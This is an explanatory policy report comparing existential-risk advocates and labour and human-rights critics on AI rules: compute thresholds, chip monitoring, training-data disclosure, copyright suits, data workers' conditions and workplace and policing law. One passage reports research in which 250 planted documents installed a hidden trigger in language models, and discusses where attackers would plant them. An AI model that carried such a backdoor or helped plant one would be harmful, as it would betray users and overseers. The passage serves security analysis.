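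Both the EU and California count post-training, the further training that follows the main run, when the original developer does it. But if another company modifies the model, the Commission normally holds that company responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than most companies could afford. MIRI's draft treaty would close much of this gap by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists this limit along with those in other proposed agreements.

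A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, so the pressure was not purely commercial. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change.

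In *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, written before the 2024 summit, the Centre for Future Generations asked governments to lower the 10^25 threshold periodically as algorithms improve, and to raise it only if models above it turned out to be safe.

A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone make a pathogen should fall as such models need less computing power to train, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models should rise as those models use more. The EU has chosen to target the most advanced models, and it compares each model with the best of the day. A model could therefore leave the stricter tier because its competitors had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before.

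Labour and human-rights critics instead object that harm does not depend on a model's size. AI Now and its co-authors made a related argument in 2023, before the EU had settled on a compute threshold. They warned legislators against focusing on new chatbots and overlooking the statistical models that predict patients' health risks or allocate welfare benefits. A model that uses a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations can still cut off a family's income.

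As with a pause, the two groups conflict only if legislators pass a size-based law instead of a use-based one, or if regulators have too few staff to enforce both. In California, unions and AI safety groups supported the same size-based bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

### Capability, revenue and the number of people affected

Capability tests directly measure what existential-risk advocates fear, and the EU's law already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its compute threshold. But these tests have to wait until there is a model to test, while a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Compute therefore works better as an early warning, and regulators can then use capability tests to decide which of the large models need strict rules.

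California's law sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue roughly indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and ordered a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

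The Future of Life Institute's April 2023 policy brief describes another option, taken from the economist Anton Korinek, in which a national agency could choose which advanced systems to supervise by their compute or by the number of people they affect. Hiring software that scores millions of applicants might then qualify despite its small size, if the agency counted it as advanced. But a test based on the number of people affected would miss a program that decides benefits in one town, or a dangerous model used by fifty researchers.

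### Monitoring chips and data centres

A compute threshold works only if a government can find out who has crossed it. FLI argued in 2023 that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because it is measurable and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. FLI wanted customer checks and chip software, and it also asked governments to monitor how data centres use their computing power. American export licences did not provide this monitoring. They covered only shipments to certain countries, and some Chinese companies had avoided them by renting chips through cloud services.

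Large training runs are much easier to detect than small ones. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 11,600 of them for 90 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Sixteen chips, which would fit in a small office, could train the 7-billion-parameter model in five months. Monitoring for large training runs can therefore help enforce a limit on the largest models, but it would do little to find the software that rejects job applicants.

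FLI cited a design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University for the chip software. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the records to check whether the developer had described the run truthfully.

The privacy risk depends on what the chips record. A meter that counts operations shows a government how much computing a customer used, but a snapshot could reveal what the customer was building. It could also expose personal information, because models sometimes memorise their training data. A hospital training a model on patients' records would have good reason to object, as would a human-rights group renting chips in a country whose government it was investigating.

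In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk, writing for FLI, addressed a narrower kind of monitoring, developers' checks on their customers. They wanted these checks to be no more intrusive than necessary, to protect trade secrets, and to avoid giving developers information that would harm competition. Those limits were meant to protect businesses from one another. A law on chip monitoring would also need to limit what the government could do with the records.

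The lower the threshold, the more people such monitoring would affect. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Inspectors enforcing the highest limit could concentrate on a few very large data centres. MIRI's proposed treaty, which sets the lowest limit, would require a hospital with 17 H100 chips in one cluster to register them and allow inspections.

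## Rules on training data and on the workers who prepare it

Labour and human-rights critics have asked for rules on the data and human labour that AI developers need in addition to chips. They want to know whose writing and pictures a company copied, and on what terms. They also want better pay and protection for data workers, who label, rate or filter the material that companies use to train and moderate AI.

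### Disclosure, permission and payment

Documentation means recording what is in a dataset, where it came from and how the company collected it. The company can keep this record private. Disclosure means showing some of the record to the public, a regulator or someone whose work may be in the data. Neither documentation nor disclosure restricts which data the company can use.

A permission rule lets owners keep their works out of training data. Under an opt-in rule, a company needs the owner's agreement before it copies a work, and under an opt-out rule, it must leave out works whose owners have objected. Permission is separate from payment. In the United States, a band can record a cover of a published song without the songwriter's consent if it pays a set fee, while a photographer who releases a picture under a free licence gives permission without payment.

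Disclosure might show the illustrator who lost commissions to an image generator that its developer copied her drawings, and a permission rule would let her refuse next time. Only payment would replace any of her income, and it might not replace much. If a developer spent $1 billion on licences for a billion pictures, at the same price for each, she would get a dollar per drawing.

In March 2023 Gebru and colleagues accused AI companies of "massive data theft", but did not ask for licence fees. That July, Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who has sued several makers of image generators, told a Senate subcommittee that artists wanted consent, credit and compensation.

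Copyright does not protect someone whose address or diagnosis is in the data, because facts cannot be copyrighted. Privacy campaigners therefore want separate limits on personal data, such as requiring developers to have a lawful reason for collecting it and to delete it on request. European law already requires a lawful reason, but the EU's data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a developer's "legitimate interest" could be enough without each person's consent. Deletion is harder because, although a developer can remove a record from the dataset for its next model, it has no reliable way to remove one person's details from the parameters of a finished one.

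### What developers already have to publish

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required form as a "common minimal baseline". According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers have to post the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, and can say less about data they have licensed. For text and images copied from the web, larger companies have to name the top 10% of domains by volume. An illustrator might find the big portfolio site that hosts her work named in the summary, but probably not her own small website.

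The EU's AI Office can now check the summaries. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that the office will not audit the content itself, but it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. A false summary could therefore go unnoticed unless an outsider had reason to doubt it.

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small developers. Companies must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the company collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The answers can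 be very general. OpenAI, for example, lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to punish violations under its unfair-competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own trade secret.

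In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force.

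The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. In another brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summaries to ingredient labels, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

Existential-risk advocates also have a stake in the case. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest but the lawsuit as important because it previews constitutional arguments. If judges decide that a state can rarely require a developer to publish facts about its product, companies could use that decision against another California AI law, SB 53, which requires them to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

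### What courts have decided about permission and payment

To decide whether training on copyrighted work requires permission, American courts have mostly asked whether it is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original.

| Case | Result so far | Latest reported status |
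|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Final approval of a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta won on fair use because the authors' evidence was weak | Trial scheduled on other issues, as of July 2026 |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copying to train a competing legal search tool was not fair use | Appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026 |
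| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | No ruling on fair use | Awaiting a decision as of 2 November 2026 |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU) | An adviser to the court thinks some chatbot answers may infringe publishers' rights | Non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026 |

Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 pirated books under a settlement, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement is for the piracy, not for training chatbots on copyrighted books, which the judge had already found lawful. By his reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more.

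The Ross ruling is better for creators, though it concerns an unusual product. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Contractors wrote Ross's training questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The court found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes for essentially the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from the judicial opinions themselves, which are free to use, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

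Ross's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights-holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the court's reasoning still threatens companies sued over generative AI. The illustrator could use that reasoning, since an image generator that makes book covers competes with her directly. But its developer would reply that the generator has thousands of other uses.

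The New York case could settle more, because publishers there are suing over 10.8 million works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several briefs attack the theory of market dilution, which holds that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing work, even if none of it copies theirs. The illustrator complains of this kind of harm. The US government told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

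A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. In the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Disclosure therefore matters even to people who mainly want payment, because a case about copying is hard to win without evidence of what the company copied.

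Szpunar (2026) finds in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves reproducing protected works, but that the data-mining exception does not unreasonably harm their owners. If the court agrees, European creators will have to rely on opting out. That will not help with works a developer has already collected, or with copies on websites the creators do not control.

### The evidence on data work

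Companies publish little about their contractors, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits and workers. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* on about three dozen Kenyans who had labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm, Sama. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse and torture. The labels helped train a filter for toxic language.

Perrigo drew on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. They said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. The payslips are strong evidence about pay, but four interviews cannot establish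 how common the psychological harm was.

There is also evidence about the health of a larger group, who moderated Facebook posts rather than text for a chatbot. In late 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators, and that about four-fifths of the cases were severe. The assessments were part of the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and its contractors. They had no comparison group, and people who felt unwell may have been more likely to join the lawsuit. Even so, there were fewer than 200 claimants, so 140 diagnoses are hard to dismiss as isolated cases.

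The claimants also allege that they lost their jobs for organising a union and that Meta's next contractor refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the claims proceed. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 moderators, at least $1,000 each.

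The Data Workers' Inquiry, launched in July 2024, asks data workers in several countries to do the research themselves. Gebru's institute, DAIR, and two German institutions support it, according to *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024). Workers choose the questions, help interpret the answers, and decide how to present them. This can uncover practices that an outside researcher would not think to ask about, and colleagues may speak more freely to one another. However, the participants are not a random sample, and the project's stated aim is to be "a catalyst for change". Its accounts are good evidence of what can happen in this work, but they don't show what share of workers are affected.

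### What data workers ask for

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Two months later, four workers from the ChatGPT project petitioned Kenya's parliament to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. A global alliance of moderators' unions, launched in Nairobi in 2025, has asked for a living wage, limits on exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas, mental-health care that continues after people leave the job, and freedom to join a union.

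Researchers also score the largest data-work platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, Ankers Brailsford describes these criteria and cites testimony from workers who thought they were applying for call-centre jobs. Under a rule on contracts, the moderator in Nairobi would at least know what she would be reading before she accepted the job.

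Higher pay would cost developers little. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, which at $12.50 an hour would buy 16,000 hours of work. Raising take-home pay from $2 to $6 an hour would have added $64,000. By comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. But a contractor such as Sama that raises pay on its own may lose its client to a competitor with a lower price. Workers would therefore gain much more from the right to bargain with OpenAI, which sets the budget, than from the right to bargain with Sama.

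Outsourcing also makes it unclear who is responsible for the workers. In the copyright case, Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for copying by its contractors. Data workers want a similar rule for labour that would make developers responsible for conditions at the firms they hire. Neither the EU's training summary nor California's disclosure law contains such a rule. European countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt an EU directive that could give employee status to some people who label data through online platforms, but it does not protect workers in Nairobi.

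### What existential-risk advocates want done with data

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and policy brief did not cover data workers, payment for creators or the publication of training data, although the institute has since endorsed data rights in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Advocates have their own reason to care about data workers. Developers use human ratings to make models safer, and a moderator who must judge 250 disturbing passages in a shift will probably misjudge some.

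Safety researchers have focused on what developers should leave out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of that subject but about as well as the others on unrelated tests. Further training on 300 million tokens had only limited success in teaching them the missing material.

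That result matters most for open-weight models, because people who download a model cannot remove a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, and a much more capable model might work out the removed information for itself.

Filtering may also exclude some people's writing from training data. Bender and colleagues pointed out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers who discarded web pages containing words on a list of obscenities also discarded writing by gay and transgender people, who use some of those words about themselves. Labour and human-rights critics would therefore also want to inspect filters that remove weapons material, in case they removed ordinary medical advice. But publishing everything these filters removed would help would-be attackers find weapons material.

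### Whether limited disclosure could satisfy both groups

Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose model architectures as well as training data, and the two groups conflict most directly over architectures. If a company found a network design that needed half as much computing power, the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty could forbid the company to publish it, because others could use the design to train dangerous models more cheaply. The critics' demand, taken literally, would require the company to publish it.

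Security is another argument for keeping some data sources secret. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in training data were enough to install a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker who knew which websites a developer used would know where to plant such documents. However, attackers can already assume that developers copy most of the public web, and outsiders who know the sources can help find planted documents. Publishing a list of the domains in last year's data is therefore unlikely to do much harm.

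xAI gives a commercial reason for secrecy, arguing that even a partial list of its sources could tip off its rivals. That might cost xAI money, but it would not help anyone build a weapon. Legislators could let a company keep information secret for security reasons only if it explained the danger to a regulator. SB 53 partly does this. It lets developers remove sensitive passages from the safety documents they publish but requires them to describe and justify what they removed, though it also accepts trade secrets as a justification.

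Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep a confidential file on the model's architecture and the origin of its data, which the AI Office can request. Vetted researchers could be allowed to see more than the public but less than the AI Office. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, has regulators approve the researchers who study internal data from the largest online platforms, so the platforms cannot pick only sympathetic ones.

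| Information | Who could see it | Danger if everyone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Main websites and datasets | The public | Small |
| Whether a particular drawing is in the data | Its creator | Very small |
| The full dataset | Vetted researchers, under supervision | Exposes personal information and republishes copyrighted work |
| Weapons material that a filter removed | The regulator and a few cleared experts | Large |
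| Architecture and training methods | The regulator | Could make dangerous models cheaper to train |
| Contractors' names, pay and health care | The public | None for security |

Most existential-risk advocates could probably accept this arrangement, although each additional person with access to an architecture could leak it. The critics would lose little if only the regulator could see architectures, because most of the harms they describe come from data, labour and the way companies use models. A network's design rarely explains why a chatbot reveals someone's address, for example. The critics also have reasons not to want full datasets on the open web, where strangers could search them for people's medical details.

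Disclosure to a regulator would not be enough for the illustrator, because an official who knows that a company copied her drawings may have no duty to tell her. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners demand the relevant records from a developer if they reasonably suspect that it used their work. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. The illustrator would learn whether the developer had used her drawings, but not how to build the model.

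Critics who distrust regulators would still object to the confidential part. If AI companies captured the agency, it could ignore what was in its files, and nobody outside would know. Independent researchers reduce that risk only if they can publish what they find without the companies' approval.

The moderator in Nairobi needs disclosure about working conditions, but none of California's 12 disclosure topics covers who labelled the data or what they earned. A developer could publish its contractors' names, hourly pay and counselling arrangements without revealing anything about its architecture, so existential-risk advocates would have no security reason to object.

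## Rules on AI at work, in policing and in public services

Labour and human-rights critics focus mostly on rules for employers, police forces, benefits offices and other organisations that use AI on people. They want to ban some uses and attach conditions to others.

A ban makes a use of AI illegal however well the software works. If a use stays legal, a fundamental-rights impact assessment requires an organisation to study whom a system could harm, and how, before first using it. A right to explanation lets a person ask what part the software played in a decision and what the main reasons were. In human review, somebody with the power to change the result examines the case, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal.

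Critics also want employers to consult workers before introducing AI. An employer that consults must listen to workers' representatives but can then make the decision itself. Collective bargaining requires the employer to negotiate, although an American employer can usually impose its last offer if talks reach deadlock.

A ban or an impact assessment could have stopped the hiring software before it marked down the applicant who had cared for her father. She would get an explanation and a review only afterwards, and only if she knew that software had scored her.

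### The AFL-CIO's programme

The AFL-CIO, whose 63 unions represent nearly 15 million workers, published its first full programme on AI in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight priorities, starting with bargaining. Employers would negotiate with unions before adopting new technology, and would have to give workers advance notice, income support and retraining if it eliminated jobs. Employers would also need workers' consent to collect data about them. A human would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal against decisions on schedules, pay, discipline, hiring and firing. A nurse who thought the software was wrong could override it without being punished.

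Unions also want a say before a product exists. The AFL-CIO would require AI researchers with taxpayer funding to involve workers and unions. It would also require public agencies to negotiate with their staff early in development, before adopting AI tools that affect jobs or services. It does not ask for the same role in large AI companies' private research.

The programme does not limit how powerful a model may be. One of its promoters, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, did use the language of existential-risk advocates in the AFL-CIO's announcement, where she said that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". But the laws she then fought for in California were about how employers manage staff, the use of cameras, and customer service.

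### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, two days before the AFL-CIO published its programme. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to limiting the use of customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good staff. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he considered some of these uses "partially covered" by forthcoming privacy regulations.

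The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower version, SB 947, in 2026. He dropped the limit on customer ratings, the duty to tell workers before using the software, and the duty to tell job applicants about it. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, explains what the legislature passed. No employer, public or private and of any size, may discipline or dismiss a worker solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a human must corroborate it, and the employer cannot use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the worker of this and say whom to contact.

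The bill became weaker over the summer. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and gave workers the right to a copy of up to 12 months of their data. In the version CDF describes, the reviewer may corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, and so may repeat the software's mistake if that data is faulty. The worker gets only a "meaningful, objective description" of the data.

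The committee's analysis describes a delivery company that installed AI cameras in its vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. If the company dismissed a driver over such an alert, the law would require someone to check it, and the footage would probably clear him. But these drivers lost a bonus. Withholding a bonus is probably neither discipline nor dismissal, so the company might not have to check anything. The review rule also does not apply to hiring, so it does not help the applicant who cared for her father.

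Business groups objected to the cost of the bill, and told the committee that it regulated low-risk software and exposed even the smallest firms to lawsuits. The complaint about low-risk software is weak, because the final text requires a review only when software is the main basis for disciplining or dismissing someone. Small firms have a better argument, because they get no exemption and may have no personnel department. But the civil penalty is $500, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order reinstatement, which is more likely to worry a large employer.

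The bill's supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. The new law is aimed mainly at this practice. It will do less about managers who already sign off on whatever the software recommends.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists several companion laws on particular uses of AI. One bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and another bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotional states or collects their neural data. Others require that licensed health professionals remain the decision-makers in clinical practice, that public-school employees be human, and that businesses connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of a request.

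Unions had warned Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health-care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who welcomed the new laws, answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, where software scores her empathy. She has struggled with the software because her voice is hoarse. One of the first questions about the ban on inferring emotions may be whether it covers empathy scores.

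### What European unions want

In December 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation called for an EU directive specifically on algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. The confederation wanted humans to stay in control of decisions and unions to help assess systems before employers introduced them.

People who work through apps have already won much of this. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026 bars platforms such as Uber from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or predicting whether someone will join a union. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems with workers' representatives. The directive gives none of these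 rights to warehouse workers whose shifts and targets come from similar software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law that would protect all workers, but only the European Commission can propose one.

Under the AI Act, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but they will not have to negotiate with them. However, the amended Act lets member states pass laws that protect workers better and encourage collective agreements that do so (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

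### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, won its first AI terms in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios cannot require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. They also agreed that AI is not a writer, so a studio cannot generate a screenplay and pay someone the lower fee for rewriting it. The contract treats that person as the first writer.

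WGA members ratified a new contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 terms until May 2030 and adds a requirement that studios notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. This is less than the "explicit consent and compensation" that the AFL-CIO wants for such training.

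The rest of the contract helps explain why. In its summary of the deal, the WGA calls the health fund a key focus of the talks, and the companies agreed to pay an extra $280 million into it. Union negotiators have to weigh AI terms against health care and pay, and in a shrinking industry many members will reasonably put their health insurance first.

### Bargaining compared with legislation

A contract can cover details that a legislature would probably never consider, such as the fee for rewriting an AI-generated screenplay. The people who negotiate it know the work, do not need a governor's signature, and can revise the terms every few years as the technology changes.

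However, a contract protects only the people it covers, and about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. The writers could win AI terms because they could stop production, a power the moderator in Nairobi does not have over the company that ultimately buys her work. The guild's contract also binds only the studios that signed it, not AI developers, so the guild also lobbies for laws on training data and supports copyright lawsuits against developers.

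California's law reaches every employer in the state, including those that would never agree to bargain, but it sets a low minimum. A union can waive the law in a contract that sets pay and working conditions and includes its own protection against algorithmic management. A strong union can use the waiver to get rules that suit its members' jobs, but a weak one might come under pressure to accept vaguer protection than the law provides.

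In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the California laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but added that much remained to be done. None of the laws requires employers to negotiate before they adopt a system, which the AFL-CIO put first. Workers without a union will learn that software helped to dismiss them, but will have no say in whether their employer buys it.

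### What rights groups asked of the EU and what they got

In July 2023, Human Rights Watch and 149 other organisations asked the EU to use the AI Act to ban remote biometric identification in public places, with no exceptions, according to Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. This software identifies people at a distance, usually by their faces, either live or later from recordings. The groups also wanted to ban systems that predict crime or profile suspects. In Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), Amnesty, European Digital Rights and their allies compared the finished law with their demands.

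| What the groups asked for | What the 2024 law contains |
|---|---|
| Ban on live facial recognition in public places | Police may use it for listed crimes, with court approval |
| Ban on facial recognition from recordings | No ban, and safeguards that the groups consider easy to circumvent |
| Ban on predictive policing | Partial ban |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education only |
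| Impact assessments that involve affected people | Assessments by some users, with no duty to involve anyone |
| Public register of high-risk systems | Public register, but a secret section for police and migration authorities |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| Same rules for exported systems | No such rule |

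A ban on live facial recognition would not have prevented the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020, because police ran the software on a still from a shop's recorded security video. The software wrongly matched the still to his driving-licence photo, and police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a facial-recognition match alone.

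Live recognition has a stronger defence, because police could use it to find an abducted child. But to find one child, the software has to scan everyone who walks past. If 200,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, officers will get 20 false alerts. European legislators decided to accept these drawbacks in the gravest cases. Amnesty and its allies consider every such use in public spaces a violation of everyone's rights, and fear that the exceptions will make the practice normal.

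The law protects migrants least. It bans employers from using software intended to read emotions, but European Digital Rights (EDRi) points out that the ban does not stop border authorities from using AI "lie detectors" on people seeking entry. The list of high-risk systems also omits fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration so that authorities can prevent it. According to Access Now's *Protect Not Surveil*, AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply with the law until 2030.

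The groups did persuade legislators to put duties on organisations that use AI as well as on those that make it, and to include impact assessments at all. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* calls the bans "dangerously watered down" but values the precedent that a democracy may forbid some kinds of AI altogether.

The impact assessments are the clearest case of a demand that legislators kept but weakened. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* shows that the groups wanted both developers and users to conduct and publish them, with affected communities taking part. Late in the negotiations, legislators removed the requirement to involve outsiders. The law also exempts most private employers, so the recruitment firm that rejected the applicant would not have to do an assessment. Organisations that are covered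 must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but Amnesty and its allies found no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them.

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal suggests how much that omission could matter. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model that, as Amnesty documented in 2021, treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded money back, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Anyone who had to write down the model's inputs would have noticed nationality among them. But an agency could still have used the model after recording the risk of discrimination and promising to handle complaints.

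People can challenge some decisions after they are made. Since 2018, the EU's data-protection law has let a person demand human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as rejecting a job application. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with serious effects. Amnesty and its allies doubt that people will get meaningful explanations in practice. They also wanted public-interest organisations to be able to complain on behalf of those affected, since a parent who has just lost a benefit, for example, is unlikely to investigate a risk model alone.

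Legislators have since delayed much of this. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for employment, policing and credit to December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities. It also weakens a duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use. Human reviewers need that understanding to notice the AI's errors.

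The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the same amending law added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A ban can usually take effect sooner than an assessment regime because a police force does not need a technical standard to stop a banned practice. This gives critics a practical reason to put bans first.

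### Where existential-risk advocates stand

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has supported some of these measures. In 2023 it wanted auditors to examine systems that affect people's rights, and in May 2026 it signed the letter in which unions asked Congress to protect workers. ControlAI, which now focuses on superintelligence, campaigned in 2024 for a ban on deepfakes. FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and several unions all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

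The committee's analysis of SB 947 lists the organisations that had registered support or opposition by June 2026, and FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI are not among them. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI applications, and it contains no rules on how employers or police use them. Unions in California, by contrast, supported a bill on frontier models that AI safety groups wanted.

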